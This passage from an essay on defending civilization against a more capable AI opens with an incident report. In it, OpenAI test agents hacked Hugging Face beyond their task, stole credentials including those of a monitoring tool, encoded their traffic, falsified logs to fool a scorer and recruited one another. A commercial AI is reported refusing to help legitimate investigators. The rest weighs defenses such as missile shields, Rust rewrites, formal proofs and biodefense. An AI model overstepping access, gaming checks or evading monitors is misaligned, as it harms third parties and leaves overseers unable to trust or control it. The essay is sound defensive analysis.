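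The agents also made little effort to hide from people. At least a fifth of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. An attacker that wanted to deceive the security staff would probably take longer to detect than these agents did.

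The agents encoded much of their traffic, which complicated the investigation. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, which it says would usually take days. A defender that depends on someone else's AI should find out before an attack whether that AI will help.

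### What limited the harm

The damage at Hugging Face was small compared with the access the agents had. They read five customer datasets, all apparently related to cybersecurity tests, and some internal records. The company found no tampering with its public models or software. A configuration mistake, an ordinary common-cause failure, let the agents use a single stolen credential to get administrator rights across several groups of servers. They held those rights for about a day and a half before the team cut them off.

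These agents were trying to pass a test. An attacker intent on destroying data or poisoning widely used software could have done much more in that time. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. One of Hugging Face's investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

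The attack was also slowing before anyone stopped it. Recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day and 1,130 on 13 July, when the last one came at 14:14 UTC. A large share of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face's team did end the intrusion, but its success is therefore weak evidence that it could have expelled the same agents at full strength.

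Nobody can calculate a success rate for attackers or defenders from cases like these. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. But companies choose much of what becomes public, undetected attacks can't be counted, and attempts that a firewall quickly stops are seldom reported. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. It says the agents are over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they run with the instructions and tools of its public products, but it calls those experiments preliminary.

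OpenAI set the scope of the independent investigation and could remove confidential material, although the investigators say they note every omission important to their conclusions. They had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

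### Blocked but not deterred

Nothing in these cases suggests that the risk of failure made an agent give up attacking. OpenAI's agents failed thousands of times but kept looking for ways around the obstacles they met. OpenAI found that they rarely gave up on a task, and that the longer they worked and the harder the task was, the more likely they were to join in.

An agent that tries something else whenever an attempt fails never compares its chance of success with an attack threshold. Better defenses make its attempts less likely to succeed but don't affect whether it makes them. In Snyder's terms, defenders can defend against such an agent but can't deter it.

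Even an agent that did weigh its chances would have had little reason to hold back. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and many of those are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An agent that expects to fail its task gains nothing by holding back (Q = 0) and loses nothing if an attack fails (F = 0), so the threshold is just the cost of trying divided by the prize. Some agents used nearly this reasoning to recruit others for risky experiments, pointing out that the recruits had already spoiled their own chances of a good score.

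Testers could cheaply make restraint worth something by giving credit to an agent that correctly reports a task as impossible.

Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, although they recognized that it was outside their task. At least one other agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, an objection that would have applied however likely the attack was to succeed.

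The nearest thing to deterrence by denial came from a check that the agents expected but OpenAI had never installed. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out the answers to their tasks and could have submitted them for full marks. They held back because they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. Expecting to fail stopped them from cheating in the simplest way, but it also sent them looking for a way to fool the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face.

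## Past attempts to make a capable enemy's attacks fail

OpenAI's agents kept attacking no matter how often they failed. Governments and most terrorist groups weigh their chances of success more carefully, so their behavior is a better test of whether denial can deter attacks. The historical cases also span decades, so attackers had time to adapt to a defense.

### Reagan's shield and Nitze's test

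The most expensive attempt at denial is American missile defense. In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked whether the United States could stop relying on the threat of retaliation and "intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles before they reached our own soil" (quoted in a government booklet; Reagan Library, 2025). He was proposing to replace punishment with denial, and the research program he announced became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

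The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers, particle beams, missiles and electromagnetic guns to attack Soviet missiles in several layers. A briefing from the 1980s, published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), put the cost of the first six years at about $26 billion. By then the administration had lowered its aim. It described a defense that would let some missiles through and strengthen nuclear deterrence instead of replacing it.

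Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, gave a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 about how the two superpowers might move from offense to defense, as the State Department's Office of the Historian recounts in an *Editorial Note*. Time reported that he set two conditions for an effective defense. It had to survive an attack on itself, since otherwise it would be a tempting target. It also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that the defender could offset one more unit of attack for less than the attacker paid to add it. The cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost divided by the attacker's, therefore had to be below 1. If the ratio is 3, the attacker can cancel $3 billion of new defenses with $1 billion of new missiles, so it has an incentive to keep building them.

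*The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, says some of Nitze's colleagues suspected he wanted to trade SDI away for an arms agreement. Whatever his motives, Nitze's test is a good one for any defense against an opponent that can keep adding to its attack.

*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) revisits a 1990 calculation by the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller for Brilliant Pebbles, an SDI plan for small satellites that would ram missiles while their engines were still burning. Canavan and Teller concluded that the plan was cost-effective at the margin. They assumed that about 600 seconds would pass between the launch of a large Soviet missile, the SS-18, and the release of its last warhead. Richard Garwin, another physicist, replied that the Soviets could build missiles that burned out in 100 seconds if they accepted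 a smaller payload.

Garwin's point matters because an interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time left after defenders detect the launch. If all the enemy's missiles start from one place, halving that reach roughly quadruples the number of satellites needed.

| Attacking missile | Seconds from launch to last useful intercept | Interceptor's reach | Satellites needed, compared with the first row |
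|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18, as Canavan and Teller assumed | 600 | 3,420 km | 1 |
| SS-18, as Stein and colleagues estimate | 360 at most | 1,980 km | 3 times |
| Topol, a solid-fuel Russian missile | 186 | 936 km | 13 times |
| Garwin's fast-burning missile | 100 | 420 km | 66 times |

This simplified version of the model ignores the time an interceptor takes to reach full speed, a delay that would hurt the defender most in the bottom row. Brilliant Pebbles, which the United States never deployed, looked affordable against the missiles of 1990 but could thus have become far too expensive once the Soviets changed their engines.

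### Interceptors, warheads and decoys

Suppose an attacker launches 100 warheads and each interceptor has an independent 80% chance of destroying its target. If defenders fire two interceptors at each warhead, the chance that both miss is 0.2², or 4%. The chance of stopping all 100 warheads is 0.96¹⁰⁰, which is under 2%.

| Interceptors per warhead | Chance that a given warhead gets through | Chance of stopping all 100 |
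|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | About 2 in 10 billion |
| 2 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 85% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 97% |

A defender who wants at least a 90% chance of stopping every warhead therefore needs five interceptors per warhead, or 500 for 100 warheads. If the attacker counts one explosion as success and will attack only with at least a 21% chance of it, four interceptors per warhead would deter it. If it would attack with only a 1% chance, the defender would need six per warhead.

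The attacker can respond by adding warheads or decoys. If it doubles its warheads to 200 and the defender still has 500 interceptors, the chance of stopping them all falls from 97% to under 1%. If it instead sends nine identical-looking decoys with each of the original 100 warheads, the defender needs 5,000 interceptors. With 500, it can fire once at only half the objects, and about 60 warheads get through on average.

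The real hit rate is below 80%. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reports that the only system now protecting the continental United States from long-range missiles hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. At that rate, and still assuming each interceptor's result is independent, a 90% chance of stopping all 100 warheads would take nine interceptors per warhead. The system has 44 interceptors. Its operators would fire four or five at every object that might be a warhead, so they could engage about 9 to 11 objects. A single missile with ten convincing decoys might use up the whole stock.

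Interceptors are also unlikely to fail independently. The American Physical Society points out that extra shots don't help if the interceptors share a design flaw or can't tell a warhead from a decoy. If the chance of such a shared failure is 10%, no number of interceptors can raise the chance of complete success above 90%. In space, where there is no air to slow lightweight objects, a balloon coated with aluminum follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon.

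Nitze's first condition is also hard to meet. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km across, and some of the radars that guide the interceptors couldn't track objects in or behind it. The attacker could set off a warhead early to create such a cloud, and a successful interception might create one by accident.

The American Physical Society concludes that the United States has spent more than $400 billion on missile defense since 1957 without producing a system proven effective against long-range missiles. The study's 2022 edition reached a similar conclusion, which the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency rejected, according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats*. But the agency has little test evidence to support its objection. Testers chose the conditions in advance,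 no test up to 2021 included complex countermeasures, and none has involved several missiles at once. The study also considered only North Korea's missiles, which are fewer and simpler than those of Russia or China.

### What one more missile costs each side

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Most of that would pay for 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors. According to details quoted in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the satellites would cost $743 billion and could engage ten missiles launched at about the same time. Because the satellites keep circling the Earth, only about 20 would be close enough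 to fire at any moment.

Calculating a cost-exchange ratio also requires the cost of the attacker's missile, which states rarely publish, so the table below assumes $100 million for a missile with one warhead. The third column doesn't depend on that assumption. It gives the break-even price, which the attacker's missile would have to exceed for the defense to pass Nitze's test. For the ground-based systems, the table assumes five interceptors per warhead and no decoys.

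| Defense | Price used | Cost of offsetting one more missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ground-based interceptors | $70 million each | $350 million | 3.5 |
| New ground-based sites, with 20 years of running costs | About $390 million per interceptor | $1.9 billion | 19 |
| Next model of ground-based interceptor | Over $500 million each | Over $2.5 billion | Over 25 |
| Space-based interceptors | $743 billion for ten missiles | $74 billion | About 740 |

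The first and third prices come from the American Physical Society. The second comes from the Congressional Budget Office's figures for a site with 60 interceptors, as reported in ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*. These are mostly average costs, so they overstate the cost of adding one more interceptor once the radars and designs exist. Correcting for this makes little difference for the space-based layer. In a simulator built by Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst, the defender needs 5,000 orbiting interceptors against five missiles and 250,000 against 250, according to Space4Peace's *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock*. At $22 million per satellite, each extra missile would still cost the defender $22 billion, and the satellites last only about five years.

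Decoys make the ratio much worse. If a convincing decoy costs $1 million and the defender has to fire five of the current interceptors at it, the ratio is 350. Space-based interceptors avoid this problem because they attack the missile before it releases its warheads and decoys. One hit can also stop a missile carrying ten warheads, which would otherwise take 50 ground-based interceptors costing $3.5 billion. But that is still less than 5% of $74 billion.

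The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026) quotes General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, as saying the Congressional Budget Office "is not estimating what I'm building". The Pentagon estimates that its own design will cost $185 billion, but the design is largely secret, so outsiders can't check whether it would do the same job as the system the CBO priced. Guetlein seems to accept a version of Nitze's second condition, since he told lawmakers that interceptors for the launch phase won't go into production if they prove unaffordable, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*.

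In *Golden Dome*, Clark asks what missile defense should be compared with, since the current alternative is threatening massive nuclear retaliation. A defender can afford to spend more to offset each missile than the attacker spends to build it if the defender is far richer or the attacker can build only a few. Offsetting ten simple North Korean missiles would cost the United States $3.5 billion, at $350 million each, which it could easily afford if the interceptors worked. But Russia has about 540 long-range missiles on land and at sea, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026), and could build more.

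The Congressional Budget Office reaches a similar conclusion about its own design, which could engage a small attack but not a full-scale Russian or Chinese one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* adds that the shield might deter small raids but encourage enemies to launch large ones. Golden Dome's aims may be narrowing as SDI's did. In October, the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) described the program's purpose as protection against attacks by rogue states and strikes on the country's leaders.

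Partial defense works better when the defender can tolerate a few failures. In April 2024, Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Around half failed on their own, and the American Physical Society estimates that Israel and its allies intercepted 60–80% of the rest. About ten hit their targets, which included two air bases, but they did little damage, largely because air bases are hard to destroy. If even one had carried a nuclear warhead to a city, it would have been a catastrophe. An attack that could permanently end human control resembles the nuclear case, because even one failure of the defense would be too many.

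### Hijackers who changed their methods

Airport screening is a more successful example of denial. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings of American planes over the next three years. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared the detectors with stronger embassy security, tougher laws against terrorism and the 1986 American airstrike on Libya. The detectors were the most successful, so in this case, at least, making attacks harder worked better than threatening punishment.

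The metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages increased. Enders and Sandler (1993) found this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* by analyzing quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model let the number of attacks of each kind depend on earlier attacks of every kind, and they looked for changes after each new policy. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, for each hijacking prevented, terrorists carried out about one other attack that took similar planning.

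The detectors could have reduced harm even if attackers replaced each hijacking with another attack. A kidnapping that endangers one person is a much smaller loss than a hijacking that endangers 150, though an assassination may be more likely than a hijacking to end in a death. Judging a defense therefore requires comparing the harm from the attack it prevents with the harm from the attack that replaces it.

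*A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) disputes the idea that terrorists always switch to other attacks. It cites research on ordinary crime in which protecting one target often reduced crime at others nearby. *Testing a rational choice model* also found that people were less likely to attempt new hijackings once checkpoints made arrest more certain. The evidence on both sides is limited. A review summarized by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures, although it accepted that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may shift terrorists toward other attacks.

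Terrorists who want hostages or publicity have many alternatives that work nearly as well as hijacking. An AI system seeking control of a country probably has fewer ways to get it, though it may find some that its defenders have missed. Checkpoints also didn't stop hijackings permanently. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried knives through them and used the planes as weapons, a plan that didn't depend on holding hostages.

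The detectors did pass a version of Nitze's second test that missile interceptors fail. An interceptor can destroy only one object, so the defender has to buy more interceptors whenever the attacker enlarges its attack. A checkpoint already screens every passenger, so ten more hijackers add almost nothing to its cost. A repaired software flaw also stays closed however many attackers try to exploit it. Weaker defenders therefore have better prospects with defenses that an attack doesn't use up.

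### Whether technology has shifted the balance

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will greatly favor either attackers or defenders, because earlier technologies rarely did. The price of computing power has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold with no visible rise in biological attacks, even though many people think biology favors offense. War deaths per person varied widely from year to year between 1400 and 2013, but he sees almost no long-term trend. He concludes that anyone who predicts a large shift from AI needs strong evidence.

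War deaths are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance, however, because strong defenses can either prevent a war or produce a stalemate that kills millions, as on the Western Front in the First World War. A critic of Tabarrok's argument lists several technologies that historians usually credit with changing the balance. Castles favored defenders until cannons could break them, machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders again, and tanks helped attackers. The long-run average can stay flat if such shifts cancel out, but a country attacked with cannons before it has rebuilt its walls can still be conquered.

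Another critic notes that the average for states is weak evidence about individuals. One person with a modern rifle or explosives can kill far more people than one person with a sword could. That change matters more for a single AI attacker than the balance between two armies does.

Tabarrok suggests that the balance between attack and defense stayed stable because the attackers and defenders were the same people. An invading country has to defend what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also makes the attacker more vulnerable. This argument is plausible for states, but it may not apply to an AI system with no cities, no population and copies on many machines. Such a system would have to defend itself only after it had seized something it needed to keep.

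Human attackers also wanted a livable world afterwards. A commenter in a related discussion argues that people have long had weapons that could make the planet unfit for civilization, and that the main defense has been persuading one another not to use them. In terms of the attack threshold, a successful attack with such weapons was worth less than restraint. An AI system that doesn't need breathable air or farmland may lack that reason to hold back, so civilization's survival so far is weak evidence that existing defenses would stop such a system. Defenses still matter, for example in keeping an AI system out of nuclear command systems.

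### Attackers who were no smarter than the defenders

None of these attackers was more capable than the defender. Soviet engineers were roughly as able as their American counterparts, while North Korea and the hijackers had far less money and technology than the United States. They succeeded with simple changes, such as another warhead, a balloon or a different target, and a smarter attacker could presumably think of those too. This history is more useful for ruling out defenses than for showing that one would work. If a weaker opponent can defeat a defense with simple changes, its designers shouldn't expect it to stop a stronger opponent with the same resources.

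The phrase "with the same resources" matters because an AI system would first have to acquire missiles, laboratories or money, and defenders can make each of these expensive to get. Nitze's cost test favors the defender wherever the attacker needs scarce physical goods. The test is hardest to pass where an extra attempt costs the attacker almost nothing and defenders must spend time or money on each one, as when staff have to read every suspicious message.

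His survivability test applies to AI with little change, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that was supposed to catch them. Defenders also need to test themselves against opponents who choose their own timing and methods, because trials arranged for the defender's convenience are poor evidence of how the defense would perform against an enemy that has studied it.

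The Cold War precedent is least useful for judging how quickly an AI adversary could adapt. The American Physical Society notes that major weapons take a decade or more to develop and deploy, so American planners had years to see a new Soviet missile coming. A new attack on software can take only hours to write. Defenders can respond that quickly only with measures they can change in hours, so any defense that requires new factories or satellites has to be ready before the attack begins.

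## What civilization-wide protection would cost

If defenses have to be ready before an attack, someone has to pay for them before knowing whether an attack is coming. No one seems to have published a price for protecting the whole world against a more capable AI, but engineers, biologists and government commissions have estimated the cost of parts of the job, such as replacing unsafe software and stopping airborne disease. Most of these plans include a cost and a schedule, but few include an estimate of the share of attacks they would stop, which is the figure that matters most for deterrence.

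### Rewriting unsafe code

Programmers who use C or C++ have to manage a computer's memory by hand. One mistake can let a program read or write outside the space meant for a piece of data, and attackers can often use this to steal secrets or run their own commands. Rust, a newer language, catches most such mistakes before the program runs. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose a nonprofit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. They estimate the cost at about $100 million over five years, or $1 a line. About $70 million would pay 43 staff, and only $5 million would buy AI services.

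Bradley and Sastry cite estimates that about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code involve memory. Removing those would stop fewer than 70% of attacks, because attackers would use the remaining flaws. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of finding each flaw, cutting 100 flaws to 30 lowers its chance of finding at least one from 63% to 26%, which is still above a 21% threshold. Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to turn to other methods, especially deceiving people.

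They also expect the project to save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities and that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million on average. Those figures seem to require about one vulnerability per thousand lines of code. If attackers exploit only 0.2%, the rate Google reported for 2026, the saving falls to about $0.9 billion, which is still nine times the cost.

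A recent translation suggests that the price of rewriting code in Rust is falling. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner used up to 64 copies of a pre-release Anthropic model at a time to turn 535,496 lines of Zig, a language with manual memory management, into Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand. At the salary Bradley and Sastry budget for a Rust engineer, plus 40% for benefits and taxes, their work would have cost $840,000, about five times as much.

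For each file, one copy of the model wrote the translation and at least two others looked for errors, seeing only the new code and not the first copy's reasoning. The copies then corrected the program until it passed Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks. The new version fixed 128 old bugs but broke 19 things, all of which the developers have since repaired. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in reporting a good result. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which confirms that the translated program is in everyday use.

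Speed also avoids a common cause of failed rewrites. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months often takes 18 or more, because developers keep adding features to the old version and then have to add them to the new one. An 11-day rewrite leaves little time for the old version to change.

Many neglected libraries would be harder to translate than Bun, whose original author supervised the work and already had thorough tests. Aas also expects translation to be easiest for projects with comprehensive tests. About 4% of Bun's new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust does not enforce all its rules, and Bun still depends on several C and C++ libraries. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* notes that no existing tool can translate every C program into safe Rust by fixed rules, so Intel uses language models too.

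At Bun's price per line, the AI work for 100 million lines would cost $31 million, six times what Bradley and Sastry budget for it, but this would raise their total by only about a quarter. Checking the results is a more serious constraint. Their 15 Rust engineers would each have to validate about 1.3 million lines a year, or over 5,000 every working day, so they would have to rely almost entirely on automatic tests.

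Some people hope to go much faster. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a Microsoft job advertisement that stated a goal of eliminating all the company's C and C++ code by 2030, with each engineer translating a million lines a month. According to PupuWeb's *Is Microsoft really replacing legacy C code with Rust using AI*, the person who wrote the advertisement later said the project was research, not a plan for existing products.

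### Proving that a program is correct

Rust rules out one family of mistakes, while formal verification can rule out every departure from a program's specification, for all inputs. The best-known example is seL4, a very small operating system kernel. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the first proof covered 8,500 lines of C, took 11 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The 11 person-years exclude reusable tools, and Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and new research.

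If the proof's assumptions hold, an attacker can't use the kernel's own code to crash it or to read or write memory out of bounds. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone running seL4, and none succeeded. One contest is limited evidence, but denial requires results like this, in which the defenders did not have to predict the attacks.

Heiser says the effort of verifying a program grows with the square of its specification's length, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Breaking a program into independent modules avoids much of this growth. If engineers could divide the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines of code into 4,700 independent pieces the size of seL4, verifying them all by the original method would take about 52,000 person-years. At $280,000 per person-year, that would cost roughly $14 billion. The real figure would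 probably be higher, because parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another.

Developers also have to update the proof when the program changes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that one new feature in seL4 took about a person-year to re-verify.

AI has already sharply reduced the labor that verification takes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with a kernel of 6,657 lines. The project took 102 days, including building a new verification framework. If the two researchers worked on it full time, that is about 0.6 person-years, a twentieth of the effort for seL4. The projects aren't strictly comparable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could draw on years of later research, but their proof also covers several processors working at once, which seL4's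 does not yet do.

The xv6 proof is 1.6 million lines long, but nobody has to read it, because a much simpler program checks every step. People can therefore rely on a proof from an AI far better at mathematics than they are, or even from an AI they don't trust, provided they understand what it proves and the checker works. This makes formal verification one of the few defenses that a weaker defender could safely delegate to a stronger AI.

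Proofs are also becoming cheap to produce. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), Claude turned a written mathematical proof into about 2,000 lines that a computer could check, for about $140. At that rate, 200,000 lines would cost $14,000. But Claude had an existing proof to follow, and people had to check that the formal statements matched the original.

Without such a guide, results are more mixed. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that an AI system proved seL4 theorems accounting for 36.2% of the human-written proof lines in its test. *Vero* (2026) finds that when AI agents have to write and verify larger programs together, their changes to the code often break their existing proofs.

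The largest effort so far is OSS-Verify, by Anthropic and its partner Theorem. Many open-source projects already have small programs that test a library by feeding it random data. An AI agent proved that such programs could not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. It worked through 239 of them, covering 123 libraries, and found hundreds of bugs.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) object in *Pre-QED* that each proof covers only the way the test program uses the library. In their example, a library reads data in chunks, and the test program reads once and never crashes. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block also gets 16 bytes of whatever lies beyond it, because the library checks each request against the block's total length instead of the amount left. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that also let attackers read beyond the intended data, cost an estimated $500 million or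 more to clean up.

Lim and colleagues propose test programs that cover every permitted way of using a library. They have published these programs for 29 libraries as a challenge for other researchers, and the programs are harder to verify. They are promoting their own method, but their example shows how a correct proof can give false confidence.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to apply proof much more widely. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argue that people can control a superintelligence only by building on systems that provably meet human requirements. AI would write most of the programs and proofs, and simple checkers would verify them. Chips would run only programs with a valid proof, and DNA synthesis machines would not make sequences that broke their safety rules. Even a superintelligence can't do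 what is mathematically impossible, so any attack that violated a proven rule would fail.

The proposal would be the strongest form of denial available if its rules prohibited the right things. It has no estimate of total cost, and the obvious objections concern what the proof does not cover.

The specification may be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI-written security software with errors that survived formal proof, including an encryption component that worked for only one of its intended settings. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) finds that AI agents tend to weaken the statement they have to prove so that the proof succeeds, and it recommends that human experts take charge of specifications. A hostile AI could do this deliberately by offering a valid proof of a reassuring statement that rules out very little. Defenders therefore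 need to understand the statement even when they can check its proof automatically.

The hardware may not behave as specified. Heiser notes that an attacker can change the data stored in some memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighboring parts of them, and that the seL4 proof doesn't protect against this or cover secrets leaked by how long an operation takes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official processor model that their own proof relied on. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but people would have to manufacture it and replace existing machines on an enormous scale.

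A proof that software works correctly doesn't cover the people who use it, either. A program that always obeys its authorized users will still obey them after an attacker has deceived or bribed them.

Proving claims about the physical world may be the hardest problem. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a mathematical definition of harm and an accurate model of the human body. In a 2024 critique of proposals to use such proofs, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that a guarantee about the world is only as good as the model and measurements that connect the symbols to it.

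A narrower rule would be more practical. Engineers could prove that a DNA synthesizer makes only sequences that an official has signed with a secret key. They would need no model of biology, but the official would still have to recognize a dangerous sequence. An attacker would then have to get past the official or tamper with the machine. This would be a real gain, though well short of a guarantee that nobody can make a pandemic.

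### Barriers against unknown diseases

Physical barriers can block a pathogen that no one has seen before. The fibers in a respirator catch larger particles because those particles can't follow the air as it bends around the fibers. The fibers catch the smallest particles because random motion knocks the particles into them. Particles of about 0.3 micrometers are among the hardest to catch, so manufacturers test filters near that size. An attacker that can redesign a virus to escape a vaccine can't easily make it evade these physical effects. Ultraviolet light also works against a broad range of pathogens, because it damages the genetic material that all known viruses and bacteria need.

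Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who directs biosecurity grants at the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, described a plan of this kind on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. It combines protective equipment, cleaner air in buildings, early detection and medical countermeasures. He says a reusable respirator costs about $10, lasts 20 years in storage and can work for six months without a new filter. At that price, respirators would cost about $3.4 billion for everyone in the United States and about $82 billion for everyone in the world, before transport and storage. He suggests filling the air in buildings with a vapor of propylene glycol, a cheap industrial chemical that kills microbes.

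Respirators protect people only while they wear them. Suppose a respirator blocks 99% of germs and someone wears it for 90% of the time they spend near infected people. They still breathe in about 11% of the germs, nearly all of them during the other 10% of the time. A better respirator would barely help, but cleaner air that removes 80% of the germs in every room would cut the dose to about 2%. Respirators and clean air therefore work much better together than either does alone.

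Barriers also give vaccine developers more time. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, sought $3.5 billion for a five-year program to help make new vaccines within 100 days. If infections doubled every three days without slowing, a single case could become more than eight billion in 99 days, so a vaccine on that schedule would come too late. If barriers stretched the doubling time to ten days, one case would lead to only about 1,000 infections in 100 days. Early detection also helps. With a three-day doubling time, finding a disease when one person in 100,000 has it, instead of one in 1,000, gains about 20 days.

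The largest American plan, the Apollo Program for Biodefense, combines all these measures. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former officials and other experts, proposed it in 2021 at a cost of about $10 billion a year for ten years. It would pay for vaccines against many families of viruses, genetic sequencing to spot new diseases, better protective equipment, and ways to stop infections from spreading in buildings. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. A $100 billion program would therefore pay for itself if it cut the chance of another such pandemic by about 0.6 percentage points. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that adequate pandemic preparation worldwide would cost about $31 billion a year.

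None of these plans includes an estimate of the share of deliberate attacks it would stop. Barriers against airborne disease do little against a disease that spreads through food, water, insects or touch. Masks wouldn't protect crops or livestock from a microbe that lived in soil, as some fear mirror bacteria could. A disease that spread long before it caused symptoms could infect many people before anyone put on a respirator. An attacker could also combine methods, for instance by cutting the power to ventilation systems just as an outbreak began.

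### Electricity, water and food

Large transformers are among the hardest parts of a power grid to replace. In 2014, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a federal study which found that losing nine key substations could black out most of the United States. At about that time, the US Department of Energy put the price of a large transformer at roughly $2 million to $7.5 million, before transport and installation. If each now costs $10 million in total, a reserve of 200 would cost $2 billion and could restore about 50 substations, assuming four transformers per substation.

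A reserve like this could shorten a blackout from years to weeks or months, which lowers the value of attacking, but it wouldn't stop any attacks. It would have to include several designs, because transformers are often custom-made. An attacker that reached the grid's control systems through one shared flaw might destroy far more than 200 transformers. Utilities would also need devices that automatically cut the power when a transformer overheats and that no command from the network can override.

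Water companies can apply the same principle by using pumps that physically can't deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine, even when an attacker controls the software. Such devices are often simple, but the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of them tiny, and there seems to be no national estimate of the cost of equipping them.

Food reserves would protect people if an attack stopped farming or transport. A person needs about 220 kilograms of grain a year to get enough calories, so a year's supply for everyone would be about 1.8 billion tonnes. At $250 a tonne, that would cost about $450 billion, plus storage. The reserve would equal more than half of the world's annual grain harvest, so governments would have to build it up over many years to avoid causing hunger.

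### The last few percent

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) why paying for most of a defense can achieve very little. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the seawall on their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the island is only as safe as its lowest wall. He contrasted this with missile defense, where one good battery may be enough to shoot down a single missile and protect everyone.

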